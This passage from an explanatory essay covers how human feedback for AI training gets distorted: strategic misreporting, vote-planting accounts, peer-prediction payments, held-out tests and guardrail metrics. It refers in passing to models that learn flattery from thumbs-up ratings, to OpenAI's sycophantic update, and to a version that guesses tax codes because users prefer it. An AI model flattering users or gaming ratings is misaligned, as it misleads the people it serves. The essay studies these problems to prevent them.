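In one of their examples, Anna cares only about short answers and Ben only about sources. The model can learn style A, worth 0.5 points to each of them, or style B, worth 0.75 to Anna and nothing to Ben. If both are honest, the model learns A, which totals 1 point to B's 0.75. But if Anna pretends to dislike sources as much as Ben likes them, their opinions about sources cancel out and the model learns B, by 0.75 to 0.5. Anna gains 0.25 points and Ben loses 0.5. In the worst case, one person who misreports their preferences like this can ruin the model for everybody.

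Removing the incentive to lie can make the resulting model less satisfying overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* people, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody gains by lying, will in the worst case deliver at most 1/*k* of the total satisfaction that the best model would, or a tenth for ten people. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which says roughly that a rule nobody can game must either follow one fixed person or consider only two fixed options. In the first case the other nine people may want the opposite, and in the second both options may be useless to everyone.

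Real groups are rarely that divided, and the researchers propose a compromise method that does better under certain conditions. It estimates how much each person values each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If three people value sources at 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1, and the first person can't change it by claiming −1. The same claim would lower the mean from 0.67 to 0.33. A small incentive to lie remains because the estimates are imperfect, but the researchers' upper bound on that incentive halves when each person judges four times as many pairs.

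The compromise assumes that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is doubtful when adding sources makes an answer longer. It also does not account for how strongly people feel. If three people value screen-reader support at 0, 0 and 10, the median is 0, so the person who needs the support does not get it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues examine two other strategyproof rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). One holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which option people prefer, not how strongly, so exaggerating has no effect. The other picks a person at random and follows their reported preferences. Lying doesn't help there either, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and in that case they do best by having told the truth.

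These guarantees apply to individuals. An attacker with 2,000 accounts counts as 2,000 people, so a strategyproof method still needs limits on accounts. Strategyproofness also offers no protection against someone who wants a worse model and reports that preference honestly.

### Paying for honest ratings

With paid annotators, a developer can reward honesty directly, even when nobody knows the right answer. Peer prediction pays people according to how their ratings relate to other people's. Paying for simple agreement would be a mistake, since two annotators could approve everything and always agree. A better bonus is

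agreement on the same answer − agreement on different answers

The bonus is based on how often two annotators agree on the same answer, minus how often they would agree on unrelated answers. Two annotators who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they get 0. If two honest annotators each approve 80% of answers, they would agree on unrelated answers 68% of the time by chance. If they agree on the same answer 85% of the time, their bonus is based on the 17-point difference.

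Peer prediction schemes usually guarantee only that honesty earns the highest score on average if the other raters are honest too. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this may not be enough for someone whose reward isn't proportional to the score, such as an annotator who gets a bonus for passing a threshold. They designed a version for yes-or-no ratings that covers such cases. Peer prediction also needs several people to rate the same answer, so it can't be used for most private chats, and an annotator who spots a mistake that everyone else missed will lose money.

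### Keeping the target and the test apart

None of these measures protects a signal from the developer's own training, so the developer also needs evidence that it never trains on. Holding back some users' ratings can reveal that a model has learned the quirks of particular users, but it can't reveal flattery, because the users whose ratings were held back like flattery too. The test should use a different kind of evidence, such as expert checks or recorded outcomes.

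Even a separate test becomes less reliable if a team keeps using it to pick the best of many versions, as companies did with private testing on Arena, so teams should use it sparingly and near the end of development. Meta's 65% ceiling on win rates is a cruder way to avoid optimizing too much for one score.

It also helps to pair each target with a second metric that should not get worse.

| Target | Metric that should not get worse | What the second metric can reveal |
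|---|---|---|
| More thumbs-up | Errors in answers that experts check | Pleasing but wrong answers |
| More accepted code suggestions | Share of accepted code still in use after a month | Suggestions that are easy to accept but of little use |
| More users returning daily | Share of returning users with the same problem as before | Visits caused by failed answers |
| Fewer corrections | Errors in a random sample of uncorrected answers | Mistakes that users no longer notice |

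Adding more of these metrics doesn't always help. If a team has ten independent ones, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version will set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time. People soon learn to ignore alarms like that. A team does better with three or four, and should decide before the test how large a decline it will tolerate.

Some damage shows up only later, and some doesn't show up in any metric. Waiting for outcomes addresses the delayed damage but slows releases. Experts also need the power to stop a launch over damage that metrics miss, as OpenAI accepted after its sycophantic update, but they can end up using this veto to enforce personal taste. A reasonable rule would require anyone who objects to describe the behaviour and supply example conversations, and then give the team a week to test whether the problem is real.

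### How a small team could combine these

Suppose six people run an assistant that prepares invoices for 40,000 small businesses, each with one account. They could organise their feedback like this.

| Step | What the team does | Distortion it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records every request, including errors, cancellations and requests with no reaction | Failures that drop out of the score |
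| Limit | Counts one randomly chosen rating per business per week | Planted votes |
| Separate | Trains on ratings and edits, but never on survey answers or later outcomes | Gaming of the test |
| Ask | Invites the users of randomly chosen conversations to give a verdict | Selection bias |
| Compare | Runs an A/B test with one target and three metrics that should not get worse | Gains in one metric that hide losses elsewhere |
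| Wait | Checks after 30 days how many invoices had to be reissued | Mistakes that users discover late |
| Decide | Applies limits it wrote down before the test, and hears objections | Wishful reading of good results |

A new version raises the share of thumbs-up from 50% to 56%. Among about 1,000 invited users of each version who respond, 80% are satisfied with the old version and 81% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 30 days, the team checks one invoice from each of 10,000 businesses per version. Businesses have had to reissue 4.0% of the old version's invoices and 4.8% of the new version's, a gap almost three times its standard error.

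Meanwhile, a team member has noticed that the new version guesses missing tax codes, whereas the old one asked for them. Users like answering one fewer question and learn weeks later that the code was wrong. The team would have launched the new version if it had relied on ratings alone. Instead, it restores the question and tests again.

The full process adds at least a month to a release, so the team can't use it for every change. It could reserve the process for changes to the model's training or instructions, and release a new button colour after checking the logs. It shouldn't decide by how big it expects the effect to be, because it can misjudge that. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance.

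### How much to reveal

X publishes the Community Notes code and releases the ratings after 48 hours. This let Truong and colleagues test the system without X's permission, and it let Selvam and colleagues find a weakness that X could then address. Attackers can download the same files and test their attacks in advance. Selvam and colleagues estimate that analysing all the notes costs no more than $20, and they see no way to raise that cost much without giving up transparency. Openness can also lead ordinary participants to game the system. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators start to act strategically once they understand how a system combines their votes.

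Some defences work just as well when attackers know about them. If each account gets one vote, an attacker still needs 2,000 accounts to cast 2,000 votes, and if the developer surveys a random 1% of users, an attacker still can't choose who is surveyed. Alarm thresholds become less effective once they are known, because an attacker who knows that 500 ratings an hour triggers a review will send 450. A developer can therefore publish its caps, weights and sampling rules while keeping its alarm thresholds private.

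Chatbot developers can't release raw ratings as X does, because the ratings are attached to private conversations. Tournesol lets users keep a judgement private but gives it half the weight, since outsiders can't audit it. This disadvantages people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone rating a video that criticises their employer. An AI company could instead let an outside auditor recalculate its scores from the full records. The public would then have to trust the auditor, and users would have to let another organisation read their chats.
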